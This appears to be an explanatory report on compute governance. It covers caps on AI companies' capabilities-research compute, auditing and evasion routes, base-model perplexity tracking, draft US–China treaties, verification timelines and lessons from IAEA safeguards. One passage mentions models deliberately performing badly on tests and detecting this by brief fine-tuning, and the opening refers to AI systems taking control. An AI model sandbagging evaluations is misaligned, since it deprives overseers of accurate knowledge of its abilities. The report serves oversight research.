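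Larsen and Dean are not very confident in any detail of the plan. They also think a year's delay would most likely be too short to prevent AI systems from taking control, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable. The AI Futures Project had already raised another objection to its own idea in August. A fixed share causes most of its delay early, while AI systems are still relatively weak. The group would rather have the extra time later, when the risk is higher and AI systems could help with safety research.

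### How much a 6% error would matter

The fuller online version, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), includes supplements on cheating. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic procedure is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong reason to look for loopholes. They argue that further auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even under that pressure, but this is a forecast about a system that had only been proposed.

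The 6% could be a share of the company's total compute or of the figure it reports. If it is a share of total compute, a company that reports 15% could be using 21% for capabilities research, which is 40% more than it disclosed. If it is a share of the reported figure, the true share could be at most about 16%. Either way, the auditor could tell a company at 15% from one at 66%. This is an advantage over a rule about individual training runs, where a violation may use less than 1% of a large cluster. But with an error of six percentage points, the auditor could not tell whether two rivals that both promised 15% had kept to the same limit.

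### Counting old and new chips

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips. The 60,000 older ones serve customers and the 40,000 newer ones do research, all of them around the clock. If every chip counts equally, research takes 40% of the compute. If a newer chip counts as 2.5 older ones, the research chips count as 100,000 and the total is 160,000, so the share is

100,000 ÷ 160,000 = 62.5%

The company's work has not changed. Counting all chips equally also creates a loophole. If a cap limited research to 15% of a company's chips, the company could comply while giving research its 15,000 newest chips. At a weight of 2.5, those chips would supply about 23% of its computing power.

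H100-equivalents, the obvious remedy, reflect only a chip's peak speed and leave out memory and software, ChinaTalk notes. How much that matters depends on what the chips are used for. Epoch AI has built an index of how many requests a chip can serve at once when AI agents work with very long texts. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that Nvidia's GB300 scores eight times as high as the older H200 on this index, although its advantage in peak 8-bit speed is much smaller. If GB300s were given a weight of eight, the company in the example would report 84%. That figure is no more certain than the others, since a GB300 running a real model, Kimi K3, reached only about half the throughput that the index predicted.

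No single conversion ratio between chips is right for every workload, and companies that mix Nvidia chips with Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips have even more room to choose their ratios. Larsen and Dean propose that companies publish their ratios with each report, which would at least let outsiders redo the calculation. Agreeing on the ratios in advance would be safer still, because no company could then pick its own after seeing the results.

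A share also doesn't measure total compute. A company that halves its research share while doubling its chips uses as much compute for research as before. Lifland therefore wants auditors to verify how many chips a company has as well as how it uses them.

### Where a company could cheat

The line between capabilities and safety research is the hardest part of the scheme to define. For example, an experiment that teaches a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. Larsen and Dean admit that they can't give a precise definition, but argue that the exact line doesn't matter much as long as no company can make large gains in capability with compute it has classified as something other than capabilities research.

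Their broad definition helps because it counts mixed work as capabilities research. It also penalises safety research with useful side effects, so a company under a cap might drop such research or describe it misleadingly. In August the AI Futures Project had suggested that companies instead publish the code and results of their safety research. A company that hid capabilities work in its safety research would then pay for the compute and share the benefit with every competitor. But researchers would avoid testing safety methods on the company's best code, which would make their work less relevant. The group suggested starting with 5% of compute under this rule and raising the share to perhaps 25% once the details worked.

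In the November version, Larsen and Dean would partly rely on random sampling. They would sample projects in proportion to the compute they use, so a company can't hide one huge project among many small ones. If 10% of the compute in the non-capabilities category went to capabilities research, 30 draws would include at least one such project about 96% of the time. For the invented company after the shift, that 10% is only about 1% of its total compute. But the sample is useful only if a reader can recognise a capabilities project from the short description the company writes.

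Work done elsewhere is harder to catch. A company could pay another firm to generate and grade training data, then bring the data in as an ordinary purchase. If the company uses 15,000 of its own 100,000 chips for capabilities research, its share appears to be 15%. If a partner uses another 20,000 similar chips on its behalf, the true share is 29% (35,000 of 120,000). The company could also do research with a competitor's publicly available model, or train on data from its customers' use. In August, the AI Futures Project proposed that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. The later version of the proposal allows training on customers' data but counts it, and would have companies state explicitly that they have not moved work outside the company.

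Dean and Larsen worry about executives who lie and about conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know of. They also expect that, without anyone lying, every doubtful project will end up in the category that suits the company. They propose making the disclosure part of documents that carry penalties, first the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later the company's financial disclosures. A chief executive who is liable for the figure has a reason to check it internally. In August the group had also suggested whistleblower protections and auditors with the same access as a privileged employee.

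Companies may object that the figures would reveal trade secrets. The percentages reveal little about how a model works, but a report every two weeks could show competitors when a large training run begins. The Institute for Progress considers such concerns manageable. It argues that the leading companies probably already know the industry's general technical facts, and that the public interest in how far each company has automated its research outweighs commercial sensitivity. It makes an exception for specific breakthroughs that foreign rivals lack. Delaying publication by a month or two would hide the timing of training runs from competitors, while auditors could still see the figures immediately.

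### The case for waiting, and for asking less

The Institute for Progress proposes preparing to slow AI research, but not slowing it yet, because it finds the evidence mixed. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, used a simple model to estimate that AI would do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, but as of August 2026 Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities. Under the institute's proposed "if-then" rule, experts would identify the kinds of automated research that pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff towards serving customers, developing applications, or researching safety and resilience.

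It also judges every policy by five criteria. A measure should target only serious and irreversible harms, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and have few downsides if the risks turn out to be small. It should not put cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. A 15% cap for every company from January 2027 would be hard to justify under the third criterion, because it would burden companies even if automated research proved harmless. Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the argument, that they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides. *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sees less need to wait for better tools. It prefers a hard cap on internal research compute to token taxes,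 bans on data centres or six-month training pauses, although it too is about what to do if a slowdown becomes necessary.

The two camps disagree less about disclosure than about caps. The Institute for Progress wants companies to publish how they divide their compute among the first stage of training, reinforcement learning, other training, research outside training, and serving customers. An auditor could check these categories more easily than a split between safety and capabilities, since a job's code shows whether it is reinforcement learning but not whether its purpose is safety. But because the categories don't separate work by purpose, they would not show whether a company had moved compute from capabilities to safety.

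The institute opposes a legal mandate to publish this breakdown, however, and would reserve mandates for information about risk management. Voluntary disclosure is easier to introduce, but a company can stop publishing the figure as soon as it becomes embarrassing. Lifland also argues that conditional plans need the same measurements as unconditional ones, because once a company crosses a threshold, someone has to check that it has cut back. That check requires a figure from before the cut, so companies would have to start disclosing before any limits apply.

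Much of the institute's plan is about building verification tools. It estimates, optimistically, that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification, and it wants a consortium of government and industry to fund prototypes and a pilot data centre whose work outsiders can verify. It also proposes a contest in which teams run small clusters under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated. The institute thinks the threat of legal action may be enough for rules within one country, without any new technology, so a disclosure scheme for American companies could start before the tools are ready.

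### What financial accounts add

Auditors already check what a company pays for compute. Anthropic filed for a share listing on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) examines the filings for information about computing capacity. Anthropic's compute costs rose 64% in the second quarter and another 77% in the third, reaching 2.9 times their first-quarter level, while revenue grew about 3.6-fold.

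These figures help estimate total compute, which a percentage leaves out. If the price of a chip-hour and Anthropic's research share had both stayed constant, its research compute would have almost tripled in six months. The company could have halved that share and still used more compute for research than before.

Anthropic's third-quarter costs include $5 billion of short-term compute, bought at well above its long-term rates. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, $5 billion pays for about 750,000 chips running for the whole quarter, and at $6 it pays for half as many. An auditor who knew only the spending could therefore misjudge the number of chips by hundreds of thousands. If she also had the contracts, she could compare each payment with the machines in the company's log and ask about any payment without matching machines. This would be one of the better checks for hidden compute. Strauss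 and O'Reilly report that Anthropic had not filed its contracts to buy compute from its main cloud suppliers.

Anthropic usually contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and it has agreed to $161 billion in five-year equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom. A regulator considering a cap on a percentage of compute could use such commitments to estimate how much total compute is likely to grow. The leases also make Anthropic's compute costs harder to compare over time. It used to record most of its compute as an expense when the capacity became available, but it treats leased equipment more like an investment and spreads the cost over several years.

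The filing does not state how much of the contracted capacity has arrived or is in use, or how many tokens Anthropic's models processed for customers. Strauss and O'Reilly want the Securities and Exchange Commission to require standard figures of this kind, just as it requires oil and gas companies to report their production. They want to inform investors, but token counts would also help check the largest category in a paced company's disclosure.

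Suppose a company's models process 10^15 tokens for customers in a quarter, using 100 billion parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, that takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which about 63,000 H100s could do in the quarter at 40% utilisation. At 10% utilisation, which is normal when a model writes long answers, it would take about 250,000. If the company claimed that a million H100s were serving customers, an auditor would have good reason to doubt it. If it claimed 200,000, that could be true, or the company could be using many of those chips for research.

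Company accounts can't show whether research was meant to make a model safer or more capable, because accounting rules treat both as the same kind of expense.

### Measuring the model instead

OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 was to track base-model perplexity, which measures a result of research and not the resources that went into it. A base model is one that has finished the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text, but has not yet gone through reinforcement learning or other refinement. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text:

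Perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. If the probabilities for three tokens were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity would be 4, meaning that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a rule could limit how fast perplexity falls.

Unlike compute shares, a measure like this doesn't require weighting different chips or separating safety research from capabilities research. It also captures improvements from work on a partner's chips. If a company found a method that made training twice as efficient, the perplexity of its next base model would probably change even if research stayed at 15% of its compute.

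The main weakness of a perplexity test is that much recent progress comes from training done after the base model is finished. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a base model, so the test would have shown no progress between them. A company under a rule based on this test would have a strong incentive to put its compute into reinforcement learning.

The test text would also have to be kept out of the training data, or a model's score would overstate its ability. Models divide text into tokens differently, so evaluators would have to convert the scores to a common unit, such as uncertainty per character. A company could also submit an old model and keep a better one in-house. To rule that out, an auditor would have to know what the company had trained, which requires the same workload log that the compute disclosure relies on.

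Governments could use both kinds of measure. In August the AI Futures Project suggested setting minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, then adjusting those shares based on how fast measured capabilities rise. To track capabilities, it favoured a broad index of test scores, including some private tests, over any single measure. Companies might deliberately make their models perform badly on tests, but the group thinks evaluators could often detect this by briefly training the model on the tested task and seeing whether its score jumps.

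## Draft treaties that limit compute

A company that discloses how it uses compute answers to auditors and courts in its own country. The United States and China share no court, so under a treaty on AI each would have to check the other. How much they would have to measure depends on what the treaty demands. A strict limit bans training above a set amount of compute. A notice-only agreement allows training of any size if the state declares large runs in advance and accepts monitoring of them.

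Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, wrote the most detailed proposal for a strict limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a full treaty text with commentary. They want to halt progress, for decades if necessary, towards AI that far surpasses people at every cognitive task, and they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. An earlier paper, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), contains a draft moratorium that borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

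The notice-only example comes from Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article on what AI negotiators can learn from arms control.

### The MIRI draft

The MIRI draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra duties. At roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a model with 70 billion parameters would reach the limit after about 2.4 trillion tokens. Models that exist when the treaty starts may receive at most 10^23 FLOP of further training. A new run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs permission. Each 8-bit operation counts as a full operation, so an operator can't halve its total by switching to a faster number format.

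Scher and colleagues set the training limit at 10^24 FLOP, which between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded by mid-2025. They chose a limit this low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods get more out of the same compute each year.

The draft also requires any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility under constant monitoring. Each state has 120 days to register these clusters, listing the chips' location, type and serial numbers. It must then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction.

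A new international office, the Coalition Technical Body, would run the system under a council that at first consists of the United States and China. A developer that wants to train a model with more than 10^22 FLOP must show this office all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing after checking that it uses only methods on an approved list. At every registered cluster, the office can use cameras, sensors, resident inspectors and reruns of declared work. If these measures don't provide enough assurance, the operator must switch off the chips.

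The office could also restrict how much data leaves a group of chips. Scher and Thiergart consider this especially promising because inspectors could enforce it without seeing any code. A group of 128 chips limited to sending out one megabyte a second could still send customers over 200,000 tokens a second, because a token takes only a few bytes. But groups that train a model together have to exchange corrections to its parameters. For 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, one full exchange would take more than two days, and a training run normally needs thousands of exchanges. Training methods that exchange less data would weaken this check, so the draft bans research on them.

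The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections of suspected undeclared sites per country per year. The host must grant access within 24 hours of the council's decision. However, the council decides by consensus, so either the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory, which would look suspicious but leave the site uninspected.

Compute indicators can't verify the draft's ban on research that would make AI more capable or cheaper to train, so Scher and colleagues rely on whistleblowers, interviews and auditors inside high-risk organisations. They estimate that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 researchers in total.

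### The notice-only agreement

In Daley's example, the United States and China declare any training run above an agreed number of FLOP, which he does not specify, before it starts. Failing to declare such a run is a violation, but there is no limit on the size of declared runs. Each side gets advance warning of the other's large runs, which may prevent a panicked reaction later.

National law would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that are hard to alter without detection. A secretariat run by both states would receive limited reports based on these records and compare them with chip inventories. If the figures suggested a breach, the secretariat could request managed access, which is a visit on terms that limit what inspectors see.

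| | MIRI draft | Notice-only agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | FLOP in each run, every cluster above 16 H100s, new chips, all work on registered chips | FLOP in each large run, stocks of covered chips, use of large clusters |
| Who measures | International office, plus American and Chinese inspectors and intelligence agencies | Companies keep records and a joint secretariat checks them |
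| Routine access | Training code and data, inspectors on site | Narrow reports on chip use |
| Access on suspicion | Up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country | Managed access |
| Possible response to a breach | Sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware | More inspections or loss of market access |

The notice-only agreement needs much less routine access, but it still requires finding undeclared runs, which is the hardest task. It gives states less reason to hide runs, because they can train large models openly.

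The more severe the possible response to a violation, the less measurement error the parties can tolerate. Under the notice-only agreement, a false alarm might lead to an unwelcome visit to a company. Under the MIRI draft, a mistaken reading of a power meter could contribute to a decision to bomb a data centre. A state may act on "credible evidence" without the council's prior approval, and the draft assumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

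### Limits in other proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* lists the limits in three other proposals from 2025: *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The last column below gives the number of H100s needed to break each training ban within a year at 40% utilisation.

| Proposal | Training ban (FLOP) | Cluster speed ban (FLOP/s) | Licence or monitoring above | H100s to break the training ban in a year |
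|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | None given | 10^22 FLOP or 16 H100s | 80 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None given | None given | 800 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^19 | 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s | 80,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^20 | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s | 80,000 |

The thresholds of the training bans differ by a factor of 1,000, and so does the size of the hidden site a verifier has to find. For a ban at 10^27 FLOP, the site would have 80,000 H100s. Satellites can probably detect a site with about 10,000 if nobody disguises it, so verifiers could rely partly on searches from outside. For a ban at 10^24 FLOP, the site would have only 80 H100s, which would fit in a shipping container, so verifiers would have to track almost every chip.

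Aguirre and Miotti and colleagues would both ban training at 10^27 FLOP, but their limits on cluster speed provide very different protection. Miotti and colleagues would cap clusters at 10^19 FLOP/s, the peak speed of about 10,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at that cap would need eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre would allow clusters ten times as fast, which could reach it in under ten months.

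### How quickly a verifier must find a hidden cluster

The MIRI draft defines an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation, the largest cluster that may stay outside the monitoring system delivers

16 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 = 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s

It would reach 10^22 FLOP, the point at which a run needs permission, in about 18 days, and 10^24 FLOP, the point at which runs are banned, in five years. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in three days.

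Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which shortens each calculated time by a factor of about 2.5. Their timetable for registering clusters starts with the largest.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation | Draft's own estimate | Registration under the timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
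| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 290 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | Year 2 |

The timetable would register clusters of each size just before they could finish a banned run, except at the very largest sites, which are hard to hide anyway. This is more realistic for small clusters than the treaty text, which gives states only 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100s.

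However, most of the draft's procedures are too slow if a state hides a large cluster. A state accused by another has five days to explain itself, but 10,000 hidden H100s could finish the run in about three days. About 320 could finish it in the 90 days between updates of the register. Daley points out that if the verifier discovers a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the information comes too late to serve as a warning.

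The verifier therefore has to find the cluster before the run starts, while the owner is still buying chips and fitting out a building. This is the main reason for a rule about training to require hardware registration. Under the MIRI draft, an undeclared cluster of more than 16 H100s is a violation even if its chips are idle, so the other parties can act as soon as they find it or learn that thousands of chips are missing.

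Verifiers would probably have some time left even after a breach, because the draft's ban begins below the level of compute that its authors expect to be dangerous. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need almost ten months to reach 10^26 FLOP, so if a notice-only agreement used that threshold, the verifier would have that long to find the cluster before a breach.

If better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year, the 16-H100 limit would have to drop below a single H100 within three years to give the same protection. Monitoring would then eventually have to cover home computers. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason for restricting research, although they dislike the idea.

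### Why better monitoring exposes more secrets

In 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so each inspection would provide some reassurance, but it would also give the inspectors a chance to spy.

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes this conflict between transparency and security as present in every agreement with monitoring, but worse in some than in others. Daley contrasts missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. AI data centres fall in between because they are large and visible, but one cluster may run commercial products, military programmes and a forbidden training run.

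An inspector who measures a cluster's chips, connections and utilisation to check one training run could also learn how quickly a state can mobilise compute and which sites do national security work. Even simple totals, collected over several months, may show how often a company runs experiments or how often its chips fail, especially when combined with satellite images and hiring records. A state also has to consider what future AI systems might infer from data that its rival stores today.

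Daley thinks these fears could reinforce each other. A state that fears spying provides less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying.

In the nuclear test ban talks, opponents of a full ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but estimates of its difficulty depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each side stressed the assumptions that suited it. Opponents of an AI treaty could raise the possibility of hidden computing clusters in the same way.

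The MIRI draft is especially exposed to this problem because it lets foreign inspectors see a developer's code and data. It tries to limit the risk by supervising access, logging who saw what, and banning inspectors from taking data out of the building. Sensitive sites could have more automated checks and fewer visits. But the draft also requires the international office to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. A Chinese developer would have to assume that anything the office's staff recorded would reach the US government.

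One reply is that verifiers can learn whether a state is complying without learning much else. The sealed checking machines in Cankaya's design are meant to allow this by showing the verifier only whether a record passed. Daley calls the general requirement "filterability", meaning that the inspected state can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Managed access applies the same idea to inspectors' visits.

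These methods would ease the conflict, but Daley doubts they can end it. Researchers have shown how to reduce leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole system could withstand a hostile state. He recommends that experts from both sides test what each method detects and what it leaks before negotiators commit to positions. Scientists did this for the later ban on all nuclear tests, but it took them two decades, which would be far too long for AI.

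### When the tools could be ready

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI development and use in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One version of this verification would need simple, single-purpose devices in each data centre, and one more data centre that both sides have checked and trust to run confidential computations.

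They based this conclusion on four deliberately pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can spread large training runs over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do.
- Intelligence agencies and armed forces will use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to cover even those secret uses.

If any of these assumptions proves too pessimistic, verification should be easier than the report assumes. The report's timescale, however, depends on the more optimistic assumption that governments will pay for the equipment and let rivals help check it. A summary table rates rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Over the same period, the rating for rules on AI-enabled weapons rises only from "very limited" to "limited". Agreements to pool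 resources for a shared project are already rated verifiable.

These ratings are expert judgements. The first assumption also makes it more important to find small undeclared sites, and devices installed in declared data centres can't find them.

Scher and Thiergart think states could verify many agreements even sooner, because inspectors can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. The MIRI draft takes this approach, placing inspectors at the chips first and replacing some of them with automatic checks later. A treaty signed soon would therefore need the most intrusive access when states have the fewest tools for protecting their secrets. Waiting for better tools would reduce that problem, but the number of chips to track would keep growing.

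### The case against a limit

The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American defence think tank, considers the approach a category error. It argues that negotiators can count and cap weapons, but AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over its industrial inputs. It adds that China is behind in AI models and the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up.

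Scher and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks to their draft treaty, including that the United States would lose its lead in AI and the world would forgo the benefits of more capable AI. They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

A limit that both sides obeyed might preserve some of the lead. Existing models would stay in use, American companies would still own most of the world's AI chips, and China couldn't lawfully use more than 10^24 FLOP to train a model to catch up. NIPP's second objection is therefore strongest if China could cheat without being caught, and better measurement would make that harder.

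Daley raises another objection that verification can't address. A leading state that expects its advantage to become permanent and decisive loses something valuable under a treaty, even if everyone complies. For the same reason, it may refuse to give notice of its training runs, since a warning mainly helps the state that is behind. Scher and Thiergart note that if export controls and strong security kept advanced AI out of other countries' reach, the United States could control frontier development through domestic law and might not need a treaty, at least for a while.

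Others may find a limit premature. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to one. They argue that delay would make a treaty harder to verify, because inspectors would have to find more chips and perhaps secret state data centres. If developers had already trained a dangerous model by then, inspectors would also have to monitor inference, which is harder than checking that nobody is training a new model.

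They also sketch a gradual route that begins with joint declarations and research on verification. In the second stage, the United States and China would notify each other before major training runs, much as in Daley's example, and exchange confidential information on the location and capacity of their data centres. The two sides would negotiate a ban only in the third stage, when they would also test ways to check what each other's chips are doing.

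## Institutions that would collect and judge the measurements

Any law or treaty on compute needs someone to receive the declarations, read the instruments and decide whether an odd figure is a mistake or a violation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has done this for nuclear material for more than sixty years, but nobody does it for AI chips. The public bodies that come closest mostly test finished models, and few can demand any figures on compute.

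### How nuclear safeguards work

States that have renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty must let the IAEA check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes the basic document, a physical inventory listing. The operator of each facility itemises all its nuclear material by type, quantity, location and form, and notes any change since the last report. Inspectors compare the list with their own counts and measurements, then close the account:

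Material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

In a store of sealed fuel rods, the difference between the recorded amount of nuclear material and the amount found should be zero, because inspectors can count the rods. The difference is almost never zero at a plant that dissolves spent fuel to extract plutonium, because the plant has to measure liquids and powders. The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 1% at such plants. For a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, that is 80 kg, ten times the amount the agency treats as enough for a bomb.

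AI inspectors could count chips, as nuclear inspectors count fuel rods, but they would have to estimate computation, much as nuclear inspectors estimate the plutonium in a tank. In the earlier example of a cluster of 10,000 H100s, about 4% of the chip-hours were unexplained.

Before a nuclear facility opens, the state gives the IAEA the facility's design, and inspectors check that the finished building matches it, so that nobody can divert material through a pipe the inspectors don't know about. In a data centre, they would look for undeclared network cables. Between visits to a nuclear facility, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record the routes material could leave by.

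These measures apply to declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings near those they had visited for years. Most states have since accepted an Additional Protocol, which requires them to declare more and lets inspectors into more places at short notice. Inspectors can also swab surfaces for tiny particles that reveal past enrichment. Training a model leaves no such particles, and once an operator has erased the memory and disks, the chips probably hold no usable trace of what they ran.

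### Significant quantities and timeliness goals

A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state could make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA pairs it with a timeliness goal for how quickly inspectors should be able to detect that such an amount has gone missing. Timeliness goals reflect how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb components.

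| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Under a rule about training, the compute threshold would serve as the significant quantity. Eight kilograms of plutonium are enough for a bomb on the day a state takes them, but chips have to run for some time to complete a forbidden training run. Converting the threshold into a number of chips therefore requires a length of time, which makes the chip-hour the natural unit for hardware. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the counterpart of 8 kg is about 7 million H100-hours.

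The timeliness goal follows from the size of the site:

Longest safe gap between checks = training limit ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation)

At 40% utilisation and the same limit, the gap is 29 days at a site with 10,000 H100s, so monthly inspections would be roughly in time. At a site with 100,000, an operator could finish ten forbidden runs between monthly inspections, so such a site needs instruments that report continuously.

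A treaty could also grade chips by readiness, as the IAEA grades nuclear material. Chips already wired into a cluster can start a run immediately, while those in crates first need a building, power and weeks of installation, and memory stacks still have to go through a packaging plant.

The IAEA's tolerance for false alarms would transfer less well to monitoring AI chips. The agency usually designs its statistical tests so that a compliant facility fails no more than 5% of the time. That rate is acceptable when each facility closes its accounts about once a year, but a monitor that tests 10,000 chips every few seconds would need a false-alarm rate millions of times lower.

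### Which IAEA tools could move to AI

In a study she presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Krawec examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looks for an AI counterpart to each. She asks how hard the counterpart would be to build, whether it would need several countries to cooperate, who would want it, and whether it could start within a year. She discusses three tools in detail and rates one high, one medium and one low.

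The highly rated tool is a database of public information. The IAEA's version searches for keywords in news reports, scientific papers, government documents and social media, and adds new items twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility, and analysts confirm or discard it. A version for AI governance could collect chip shipments, patent filings and company announcements. It would not need any government's permission. Epoch AI's datasets on chips and data centres already do part of this work.

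Voluntary reporting gets the medium rating. Some states send the IAEA more information than they have to, such as records of uranium ore exports, or report monthly or quarterly instead of yearly. AI companies could likewise add summaries of their compute use to the system cards they publish with new models. Krawec thinks the threat of legislation might persuade them to do so.

A hardware inventory gets the low rating because no central authority exists to collect it. Companies would send such an authority a confidential list of every chip, processor, memory unit, network device and cooling system at a data centre. The list would probably be easy to produce, since a company that has spent billions of dollars on equipment is likely to have a record of it.

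The ratings describe how easy each tool would be to start, and the easier tools here would mostly prove less about compliance. A database of public information might show that a company bought 10,000 chips, but only the inventory, checked by inspectors, could show whether all of them are still where the company put them.

Krawec also recommends copying the way the IAEA combines its evidence. About once a year, the agency compares each state's declarations with inspectors' measurements and information from elsewhere, so it can act on a discrepancy even if no single source is conclusive. She suggests starting with a research programme inside an existing body such as the OECD's Global Partnership on AI, because nobody has yet written formal standards for verifying AI development.

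### Where the comparison fails

Material accounting can detect a state diverting plutonium because the missing material leaves a gap in its accounts. Counting chips would not reveal that an operator had used declared chips for a forbidden run, since the same 10,000 chips would be in the racks before and after. The nearest nuclear equivalent is an enrichment plant that says it makes reactor fuel but secretly uses the same machines to make bomb-grade uranium. Inspectors guard against that by measuring what the plant produces. For AI, inspectors would have to check the computation itself, for instance by rerunning it.

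Finished models are also much harder to recover than plutonium. Inspectors who discover missing plutonium a month late may still recover it before anyone has built a weapon, but within a month the owner of a new model could have copies in several countries. The timeliness goal for a training run therefore has to require detection before the run ends.

The IAEA's significant quantities depend on physics, and it has used much the same figures for decades. A compute threshold has to keep falling as training methods improve. If training became three times as efficient each year, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would have to drop to about 4 × 10^22 after five years. The safe gap between checks at a site with 10,000 H100s would then shrink from 29 days to under three hours. An AI agency would need the power to revise its own thresholds, which governments may be reluctant to give it.

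A political difference may matter as much as these technical ones. The IAEA mostly inspects states without nuclear weapons. The United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, accept its safeguards only on civilian facilities that they volunteer. Washington and Moscow verified limits on their own arsenals through bilateral treaties, using their own inspectors. An AI agreement that began with the United States and China would be more like those treaties, and Daley's joint secretariat is closer to that model than an "IAEA for AI" would be.

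### What today's public bodies can demand

Three public bodies have specialist staff who already examine frontier models.

| Body | Resource data it can demand | What it receives | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Training compute, training time and energy use of general-purpose models | Compute estimates for models above 10^25 FLOP, and documents on request | A routine supply of chip logs or meter readings |
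| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None | Models to test, by agreement with developers | Legal powers |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | Models to test, by agreement with developers | Legal powers |

The EU AI Office is the only one of these institutions that can compel an answer. As part of the European Commission, it can ask a provider for the documentation that the AI Act requires and for any further information it needs to judge compliance. It must state the purpose of the request and set a deadline, and the Commission can fine a provider for a false or incomplete reply. Since August 2026 the office has in principle been able to ask for the GPU-hour records behind a compute estimate, though it has so far preferred technical talks. It can also get access to the model for testing. The Act's articles on general-purpose models don't provide for visits to the data centre, so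 the office would have to judge the records without checking them against a count of the chips.

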